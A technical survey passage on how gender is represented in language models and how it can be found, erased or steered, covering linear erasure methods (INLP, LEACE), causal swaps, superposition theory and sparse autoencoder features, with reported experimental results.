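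Removing **g** sets every word's value along it to zero, which is not necessarily neutral. If masculine words average 3 along **g** and feminine words average 5, removal moves both past the masculine average. Setting every word to 4, the midpoint, would avoid this.

Researchers can find **g** by taking the difference of averages, as Xiao and Li did, or by using the weights of a linear probe. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) uses a third method, principal component analysis (PCA). The paper takes nine pairs of words such as *she* and *he*, subtracts each pair's midpoint, and finds the direction along which the results vary most.

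These three methods use only the activations, while distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses the model's output. DAS starts with a random direction and swaps the activations' positions along it between sentences such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because". It then adjusts the direction, but not the model's weights, until the swap makes the model continue the first sentence with *she* and the second with *he*.

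### From one direction to dozens

The idea of a gender direction comes from work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) wanted *nurse* to be equally far from *he* and *she*, while *father* stayed close to *man*. They found the main directions in which pairs such as *he* and *she* differ, and removed those directions from the vectors of words that should be neutral.

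Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, replied that this mostly hides the bias. They could still recover it from the distances between the supposedly neutral words. For example, *nurse* may be no closer to *she* than to *he*, but still be close to other words that people associate with women.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) concluded that removing one direction, or a few chosen by hand, was not enough. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps.

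1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

They tested it on 7,500 masculine-leaning, 7,500 feminine-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. Before any removal, a linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly, as expected, because they had chosen the words by their position along the direction from *she* to *he*. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. If so, the objection to controlling gender through a few neurons would also apply to controlling it through a few directions.

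But INLP can remove more directions than are needed to remove gender. Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and each is on average 2 higher for feminine words than for masculine ones. The best linear classifier gives the first neuron four times the weight of the second, because the first is less noisy, and gets 87% of words right. If we remove that classifier's direction, the feminine and masculine averages still differ, and a new classifier gets 65% right. If we instead remove the direction between the two averages, which weights both neurons equally, the averages become equal and no linear classifier does better than chance.

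*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on the gender data from the INLP study. Removing the one direction between the averages prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers had failed, so the extra rounds were probably not removing subtler traces of gender.

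*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), also by Ravfogel and colleagues, searched for the best projection directly. Their method, R-LACE, trains a classifier to predict a property while training a projection to prevent that prediction. On images of faces, removing a single direction brought the accuracy of classifiers for glasses or smiles to within 1% of that from always guessing the more common answer.

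### Why one direction is enough for a linear classifier

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a property exactly when every class has the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. A linear classifier gives each word a score b + **w**·**h**, where **h** is the word's vector. If feminine and masculine words have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, whatever **w** is. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss. The usual losses are convex, so the average loss within each class is at least as large as the loss at the average score. Giving every word that average score, regardless of what the word is, would therefore do no worse.

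To equalise the averages with the smallest possible change, they derived the formula

r(**h**) = **h** − W⁺PW(**h** − **μ**).

Here **μ** is the average over all words, and the matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

With two genders, the covariance between the activations and the gender label is a multiple of a single vector, **d**, the feminine average minus the masculine one. P therefore picks out one dimension. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and we can invert it, the formula becomes

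r(**h**) = **h** − **d** × [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**h** − **μ**)] / [**d**ᵀΣ⁻¹**d**].

The fraction measures how far a word leans towards the feminine side, and the edit moves the word back along **d** by that amount. In the two-neuron example, the measurement weights the first neuron four times as heavily as the second, but the edit changes both equally. So the best direction for reading gender can differ from the best one for editing it.

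None of this depends on how many neurons **d** involves. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found that gender in a BERT model was distributed over many coordinates, although feminine gender was more concentrated than masculine. Removing the most informative coordinate hardly affected a classifier. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies. After the edit, linear classifiers could only guess the person's gender. A small edit with INLP did not achieve this, although one with R-LACE came close.

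The edit also did little harm to the one other task tested with these vectors, predicting the person's profession, where accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labelled correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

### What survives

The guarantee applies to linear classifiers trained with a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank words by gender when feminine and masculine words have the same average score. Suppose every feminine word scores 0, while three quarters of masculine words score −1 and the rest score 3. Both groups average 0, but a random feminine word scores higher than a random masculine one 75% of the time.

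After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance, a small nonlinear neural network still identified the gender of 85.0% of words. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) comes close to removing all gender information from word embeddings, but its method removes more by keeping fewer dimensions of the vectors.

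Erasing a direction can't completely hide grammatical gender when the word itself reveals it. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary language model that uses *walk* only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. Even if number has an axis of its own, erasing that axis doesn't hide the number, because the choice of verb still reveals it. Most Spanish nouns present the same problem. Anything that identifies the word *mesa* also identifies it as feminine, so hiding its gender completely would mean hiding which word it is.

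Gender can also remain detectable within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues noted that a classifier might fail to detect gender across a whole dataset but still detect it among nurses alone. This may be why retraining the profession classifier on LEACE's edited vectors raised the gap between women and men from 0.084 to 0.158, most of the way back to the original 0.198.

Later layers could rebuild the signal from whatever remains after an erasure. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased a property from every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. They tested this on parts of speech, not gender. In LLaMA 7B, the erasure raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. A similar method that ignores correlations between neurons raised the error to 3.24, so much of the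 damage can come from the erasure method rather than from the loss of the property.

An edit at one word can also come too late, because the information has already moved to another word. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) traced how a 1-billion-parameter transformer uses the word *no* in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" to predict *any*. The information moved to *that* in early layers, to *has* in middle layers and to *landed* in later ones. Wisniewski and colleagues' study of French possessives suggests that gender can spread over a sentence in a similar way.

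### Switching *he* and *she*

CausalGym compares ways of finding directions by how strongly swaps along them change a model's output. Arora and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on 29 English tasks. The gender task uses sentences such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because". For each layer and each part of the sentence, they found a direction from 400 training examples, then tested the effect of swapping positions along it on 100 others.

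If the original sentence calls for *he* and the other for *she*, the score is

ln[P′(*she*)/P′(*he*)] − ln[P(*she*)/P(*he*)],

where P is the probability before the swap and P′ the probability after it. They kept the best score in each layer and averaged over layers. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 4.18 means that the odds of *she* became about 65 times as high.

They also ran a control in which the method had to produce *dog* and *give* instead of *he* and *she*. A method that succeeds at this may be forcing an output rather than finding something the model already uses. The table gives results for the largest model. The last column shows results for grammatical number, in sentences such as "The guard behind the managers is".

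| Edit | Gender | Gender, minus control | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap along DAS direction | 4.18 | 3.15 | 4.93 |
| Swap along probe direction | 3.58 | 4.08 | 4.16 |
| Swap along difference of averages | 1.37 | 1.99 | 3.44 |
| Swap along PCA direction | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| Swap along random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Replace the whole vector | 3.81 | 4.20 | 4.56 |

Intervening along one direction changed the pronoun about as much as replacing every neuron's activation for that word (the whole vector). The DAS direction scored slightly higher than the whole vector, but subtracting the control removes roughly a quarter of its score. The probe direction, which Arora and colleagues found without using the model's output, scored nearly as high as the whole vector, and subtracting the control doesn't lower its score.

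The same pattern holds in the six models with at least 160 million parameters. For gender, the DAS direction scored 96 to 141% of the whole-vector swap's score. The probe direction scored 63 to 94% for gender, compared with 91 to 98% for number. The difference of averages scored only 31 to 36% for gender, compared with 65 to 90% for number.

So the right direction may be harder to find for gender than for number, but gender isn't necessarily harder to control along it. A likely reason is that the average difference between masculine and feminine names includes much that is unrelated to gender, while *guard* and *guards* differ in little except number. CausalGym has no task for tense, so it can't test the original comparison between tense and gender.

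Linear discriminant analysis also supports the distinction between reading and editing. It uses the direction Σ⁻¹**d**, which LEACE uses to measure gender, but swaps along this direction scored only 0.05 for gender. One reason may be that 400 examples are too few to estimate Σ in a layer with thousands of neurons.

### Removing gender in chat models

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, edited eight chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model to name the gender indicated in a sentence, and measured

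s = P(feminine answer) − P(masculine answer).

They used s to refine the difference of averages. First they subtracted the average activations for neutral prompts, where s was close to zero. Then they averaged the rest separately for feminine and masculine prompts, giving more weight to prompts with a larger s, and subtracted one result from the other. They edited every word at a single layer, by

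**h** + λ(**v**·**h**)**v**,

where **v** is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1. Setting λ to −1 is removal. The table shows the typical size of s (its root mean square) before and after removal.

| Model | Before | After, plain difference | After, weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
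| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Removing one direction almost eliminated the difference in Mistral Nemo, but half or more of it remained in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The edit applied to every word at that layer, and the later layers received only the edited vectors, so any gender information they still used must have come from other directions in those vectors. Some of the remaining score could come from a zero point that wasn't neutral, which would push every answer towards the same gender.

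Cyberey and colleagues call s a measure of bias, but it also includes the probability gaps that correct answers produce. They replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in only half of their sentences, and in many of the others the right answer was "female" or "male". With a typical s of 0.02, at most about four of the 1,600 test prompts can have kept a gap of more than 0.5 between the two probabilities, so the edited Mistral Nemo lost factual gender along with the stereotypes. This is strong evidence that one direction can control gender, but weak evidence that it can remove bias while preserving factual gender.

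The direction also carried over imperfectly to other tasks. It was tested in Qwen 1.8B on sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job". A word's position along the direction correlated well with the model's preference for *she* or *he* (0.82), but most sentences fell on the feminine side of zero, including many where the model preferred *he*. Removal therefore corrected too little of the preference for *he*, and a stronger edit didn't help. Subtracting the average activations, computed from a third of the new sentences, did help because it moved the zero point. With that correction, setting λ to −2 reversed the model's pronoun preferences.

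They also asked the model what people with various first names do for a living. With the same kind of correction, removal narrowed most of the largest gaps between the job titles the model gave women and men. In healthcare, the model became relatively more likely to call people with masculine names "healthcare professionals". These tests covered gender and occupations, not grammar or general knowledge.

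### Side effects of steering

Sampling makes it hard to see what else an edit changes, because even an unedited model can write two different texts from the same prompt. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) kept the randomness fixed. Sampling a word is equivalent to adding random noise to every possible word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. They took a text the model had already written, inferred noise that would have produced it, and ran the edited model with the same noise. Any difference between the two texts then comes from the edit.

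*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that gender edits made with this method also changed completions that had nothing to do with gender, most notably people's professions. We would expect this if the direction combines gender with the occupations that the training text associates with it. Veloso and Schütze found the same problem with neurons, and moving all the neurons together doesn't solve it.

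*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses gender directions to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender. It varies the gender signal inside the model in small steps and checks whether the decision changes. The directions come from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes, so a changed decision could be a response to a stereotyped trait rather than to gender itself.

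### How many directions does gender need?

The results for pronouns undermine Bau and colleagues' conjecture that gender is difficult to control because it is distributed. A version of the argument would still hold if gender also needed many directions, because a researcher would then have to find and change all of them.

There is little sign that models use more than one direction for masculine and feminine in English. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* found that the first principal component mostly captures gender in recent models, although Mistral-7B seemed to need two. A third category adds at most one more dimension for a linear classifier, because three averages lie in a plane. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) computes separate directions for masculine against feminine, masculine against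 neutral and feminine against neutral. If these are plain differences of averages, any two of them determine the third. The leftover gender in Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 is the best sign that some models use more than one direction, but a poorly estimated direction could also explain it.

It is less certain that grammatical gender can be controlled along a direction. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace for whether English verbs are singular or plural, and another for grammatical gender in French. Editing the English subspace controlled whether two language models produced singular or plural words, but editing the French one did not control gender. French gender may need more directions than English number, or the method may have found the wrong one. The edit may also have failed because a noun of fixed gender has no other form for the model to switch to, as suggested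 earlier for translation.

Swapping more and more directions would help separate these explanations. If French gender occupies 20 directions, control should improve as a researcher swaps the best one, then the best two, up to all 20. If the obstacle is the lack of a suitable noun, swapping even the whole gender subspace should fail for *table*, but swapping one direction might be enough for an adjective such as *grand* or *grande*.

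## What does superposition add, and do sparse autoencoder features solve the problem?

An edit along the gender direction leaves another property unchanged only if the two directions are perpendicular. A layer of 500 neurons has room for at most 500 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents far more properties than that. If it represents the extra properties through superposition, meaning that their directions overlap, even a well-aimed edit to gender will slightly change other properties. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the overlapping directions, and have used them to change gender, number and tense in translations.

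### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them. Each number xᵢ stands for a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this word is plural". It is 0 with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

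**h** = W**x**

**x**′ = ReLU(Wᵀ**h** + **b**),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, what it stores depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, it stored the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

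### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest case with a triangle shows how this works. Place three features at 120° to each other:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The inner product of any two is −½, so activating one feature lowers the readings for the other two. With **b** set to zero, features active at strength 1 give these results.

| Active features | **h** | Readings before ReLU | Output |
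|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. Two active features are recovered at half strength, and three cancel completely. The same interference affects edits. If feature 1 is "feminine" and feature 2 is "plural", adding W₁ to a plural word makes it feminine but halves the reading for plural.

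The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and drop feature 3. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the others. Dropping the third feature and always guessing its average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, while the triangle gives 3p²/8 + p³/8. The triangle is better if p is below about 49%, and at p = 5% its error is 17 times smaller. If the third feature is only a tenth as important as the others, the triangle is better only when p is below about 11%. Overlapping rare features therefore adds little error, but an unimportant feature has to be rarer still before storing it is worth the interference.

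Elhage and colleagues found that the switch between ignoring a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it its own dimension is abrupt. They measured a feature's share of a dimension as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features j, including i itself. A feature with its own dimension has a D of 1, a feature in an opposite pair has ½, and one in the triangle has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the least important features overlapped first, and the most important ones only at higher sparsity. Frequency mattered too. When the researchers made one corner of a pentagon active more often, the other four moved away and left it more room. They thought it "very unclear" how far these results apply to real networks.

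### Distributed without superposition

A property can involve many neurons without any superposition. Chris Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* that people use "distributed" for two different strategies. In composition, a network represents a green square by activating a feature for green and a feature for square, each of which may have its own neuron. Olah gives the classic example of word embeddings, which were found to have separate directions for gender and plural. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons.

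The two strategies draw on the same limited set of activation patterns. A layer of m neurons that are either on or off has 2ᵐ patterns. If m features can occur in any combination, they use up every pattern. If only one feature is active at a time, the same layer can represent as many as 2ᵐ features. Real features fall between these cases because most combinations are rare, which leaves patterns free for extra features.

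Olah also mentions a third case, in which features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. He treats this case as trivial because rotating the axes would remove it. But it matters a lot to someone who edits single neurons, because each neuron may then respond to both gender and number, as in the earlier example with 500 neurons.

| How the layer stores gender | Effect of changing one gender neuron | Effect of a shift along the gender direction |
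|---|---|---|
| In its own neuron | Changes gender only | Changes gender only |
| Along a rotated, perpendicular direction | Changes gender and other features | Changes gender only |
| In superposition | Changes gender and other features | Changes gender, and overlapping features slightly |

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it, when the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. So finding gender in hundreds of neurons with a probe doesn't prove superposition. Proving it would also require showing that the layer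 holds more features than it has neurons, and that some of those features' directions overlap with the gender direction.

### What the theory predicts for gender

Gender is a weaker candidate for superposition than most features. A model that writes Spanish needs the gender of every noun, and getting it wrong usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. In the toy model's terms, gender is both frequent and important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls rare features natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

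Masculine and feminine also exclude each other, so they need few dimensions to store. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, the networks tended to give them directions with negative overlap. Two such features can share one axis by pointing in opposite directions. No noun activates both, so the ReLU always removes the interference. The three genders of German could form the triangle above, and only its first row would ever apply. This fits the evidence that one direction is often enough to control English pronouns.

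Gender comes up often, which may make it more likely to have its own neuron. One version of the toy model has a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives the neurons a special role, as in a feed-forward block. Some neurons in that version stored a single feature, but more of them became polysemantic as the features became sparser, meaning they were active less often.

So the theory gives no reason to expect gender to be more entangled with other features than tense is. Nouns are at least as common as tensed verbs, so frequency alone would favour gender. Importance might favour tense, at least in the encoder that Bau and colleagues edited, because the decoder probably relies on the encoder more for tense than for gender.

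Two things weaken the prediction for large language models. First, gender is frequent in Spanish, but Llama 3's training text is more than 90% English, so the gender of Spanish nouns may be rare enough in that text to share dimensions with other features. Second, even frequent features may overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analysed four families of open models and concluded that they are in strong superposition, where a model represents all features but with overlaps. But in their toy model, frequent features tended to have longer vectors, and strongly represented features overlapped less than weak ones.

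The overlaps can be small. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, Liu and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap,

κ = √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))),

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is 1.6%. If every overlap were that small, shifting a word by D along the gender direction would shift its reading for any other feature by only 0.016D. A later layer could easily ignore one such shift, but the edit would cause thousands of them at once.

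### Recovering the features

To rewrite a layer's activations **h** as a sum of a few learned features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in its basic form computes

**f** = ReLU(W_e(**h** − **b**) + **c**)

**ĥ** = **b** + f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and **v**ᵢ is its direction, with length 1. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix W_e and the constants **b** and **c** to minimise

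‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. There are usually several times as many features as neurons, because the aim is to recover directions that overlap. The training text doesn't need labels for gender or anything else. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most.

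*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared features with neurons on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small transformer. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to choose between forms such as *has* and *have*, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The neurons here were coordinates of the outputs of attention blocks, feed-forward blocks and whole layers. Grammatical number in this model is therefore spread over many neurons but concentrated in few features. The comparison somewhat favours features, because the researchers also kept error terms containing whatever the SAEs had failed to reconstruct. Removing the error terms for the layer outputs severely damaged performance.

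An SAE is not guaranteed to find the features that the model uses. Suppose that masculine and singular lie along perpendicular directions and that a word has both at strength 1. Two separate features add 2λ to the loss. A single "masculine singular" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector at a strength of √2 and adds only 1.41λ. If the two properties often occur together, the SAE can lower its loss by learning the combination. Editing that feature would then change number as well as gender.

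### Gender features in many languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for grammatical features in two 8-billion-parameter transformers, Llama 3 and Aya 23. Aya's developers trained it to support 23 languages, and the study used annotated sentences from all of them.

1. For each language and property, train a linear probe on the output of layer 16, halfway through the model. The probe's input is the sum of the activations for all the words in a sentence.
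2. Train an SAE on the same layer, with eight times as many features as neurons, using 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text.
3. Estimate how strongly each feature affects each probe's output, and keep the 32 features with the largest effects.

A small share of the features accounted for most of the effect on the probes. Languages shared up to half of their top features for a property, and they shared more for grammatical number, which more of the languages have, than for less widespread properties. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. This goes further than the earlier finding that languages share some gender neurons, because a single direction from an SAE trained mainly on English works for all 15 languages.

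The researchers then ablated the features that at least two languages shared. In Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. These figures are averages over all the grammatical properties, so they don't show the effect on gender alone. The test also measured what probes could detect after the ablation, not what the model wrote.

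Different properties shared some features. On average, two values of different properties, such as feminine and past tense, had 13.9% of their shared-language features in common, while masculine and singular had 40.6% in common. The researchers attribute this overlap to words that mark both at once, such as French *il*. The SAE's bias toward combinations could also contribute.

### Steering translations with one feature

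The same study includes the closest modern counterpart to the 2018 experiment by Bau and colleagues. The researchers tried to change gender, number or tense while a model translated between English, French and German, by setting a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. They also tested number and tense in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. At each step of the translation, they set the feature on the most recent token. The test sentences came from pairs like these.

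| Property | Example pair | Difference in the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | *Louis a accepté, parce qu'il* / *Charlotte a accepté, parce qu'elle* | *il* / *elle* |
| Number | *Le docteur est* / *Les docteurs sont* | *est* / *sont* |
| Tense | *Louis marche parce qu'il est* / *Louis marchait parce qu'il était* | *est* / *était* |

Gender is as easy to express here as number or tense. The model only has to output a different pronoun, whereas the 2018 model often had to output a different noun.

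Brinkmann and colleagues tested 64 examples in each setting and counted an edit as successful if a probe assigned the edited translation a different value from the unedited one. Editing one feature was often enough, for instance to produce a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one. It often failed for some properties, but the researchers don't single out gender when they discuss these failures. Even if gender were harder to change than tense in such a test, its distribution across neurons wouldn't explain the difference well, because each feature is a direction and the edit changes all the contributing neurons together.

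This success measure is more lenient than the 2018 one, which required the word in question to have the desired value. A garbled translation could also change a probe's prediction. To check for side effects, the researchers measured how often the predictions for all the other properties stayed the same. They rarely changed, so garbling probably doesn't explain most of the successes. But an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective by this second measure, so a feature's selectivity means little without its success rate.

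On more natural sentences, the edits worked in some cases but not others, and they sometimes produced nonsense such as endless repetition. The researchers had to adjust the strength of the edits for each property and language, and it usually had to be higher than anything they had observed in ordinary text. The same problem arises when someone tries to change gender through a few neurons, and using a better direction doesn't remove it.

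### Removing gender from a classifier

Features have a clearer advantage over neurons for removing gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone, and it largely did. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%.

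Their method, SHIFT, relies on human judgment instead of labelled examples. The researchers found the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, read the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Many of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. The researchers then set all 55 to zero. For comparison, they ablated the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender. They chose these neurons using the balanced test set, which SHIFT doesn't use.

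| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ideal figure for gender is 50%, because gender and profession are unrelated in the test set. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Ablating features removed nearly all the dependence on gender, while ablating the same number of neurons removed only about a third of the excess over 50%. Marks and colleagues also tried to choose neurons by reading the texts that activated them, but gave up because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

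This is what we would expect if gender is spread over many neurons. But a feature's direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so editing 55 features is a much larger change than editing 55 neurons. The number of features also doesn't measure how complicated gender is, because after LEACE erased just one direction, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender from a biography no better than chance. SHIFT's advantage is that nobody needs to label the biographies for gender or know in advance that gender is the problem.

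Later work has repeated the test with other models and SAEs. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applied SHIFT to three language models, with a faster method for finding the features, and brought the match with gender close to 50%. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved SHIFT's accuracy on professions by 1.7% with SAEs specialised for the subject matter. None of these experiments made a model use a chosen gender, as correcting a translation requires.

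### Features that respond and features that act

A feature that activates on feminine words does not necessarily make the model produce them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) computes an input score and an output score for features in two sizes of Gemma 2. Both scores use the 20 words that the feature's direction would promote if applied directly to the model's output. The input score measures how often the words that activate the feature are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the model's chance of producing one of them.

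Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Those with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the model, and those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. One feature that activated on the word *primary* had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school".

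Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of all features. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, steered texts contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 of the intended words, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter. The researchers also tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on AxBench, a standard steering test in which higher scores are better.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
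|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering made SAE features competitive with the other ways of editing activations, but asking the model still worked about twice as well. The test covers hundreds of concepts, so these scores may not hold for gender.

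This finding may explain some of the failures in translation. Brinkmann and colleagues selected each steering feature by hand, choosing the one with the most interpretable activations. This favours features that respond clearly to gender over features that affect the output. They also used features from the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found that both scores were low in Gemma 2. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on the probes had much less effect on the text. Antverg and Belinkov found the same mismatch with neurons in BERT.

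### When the label is wrong

Even if a feature affects the output, its label may describe when the feature is normally active but not what it does at higher strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose most activating texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without any edit, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they amplified the feature to a strength of 500, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, though it did so coherently in only a minority of samples. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared.

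By the same reasoning, steering a feature that activates on feminine nouns might make the model produce feminine agreement at one strength and text about women at another. Nobody has tested this for gender, but it is worth testing because the published steering results depend on strengths well outside the normal range.

The strength of a feature also depends partly on the method used to calculate it. For a fixed set of directions, several combinations of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects edits. The researchers used 12 features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to shift its choice between *himself* and *herself*, then recalculated the strengths by a different method and repeated the edit.

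On 24 test inputs, the researchers compared how much the two edits changed the gap between the two words' scores. When they matched the size of the edits at every word, the changes differed by 0.012 on average. When they matched only the overall size, the difference was 0.085. Both differences are small compared with the effect of the edit itself, so this source of error seems minor for gender. The study used 12 features for gender and six for verb agreement in the same model. It selected these groups by how well they worked on practice sentences, so their sizes don't show how many features each property needs.

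### One concept in several features

An SAE may also divide gender among several features. A larger SAE can split a broad feature into narrower ones, e.g. replacing "feminine" with separate features for pronouns, first names and nouns. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the words it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. If a feature for the word *sister* includes the feminine part of its meaning, the general feminine feature may stay at zero for *sister*, and ablating it would not remove that word's gender. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier evidence of both problems, including a finding that no fixed set of basic features emerges as SAEs get larger.

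Several features can also stand in for one another. In Qwen, the same researchers suppressed three nearly perpendicular features related to philosophical and reflective language. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three together at the same strength replaced content with placeholder text, which a strict detector found in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations just as much. The damage therefore came from those particular features rather than from the size of the edit.

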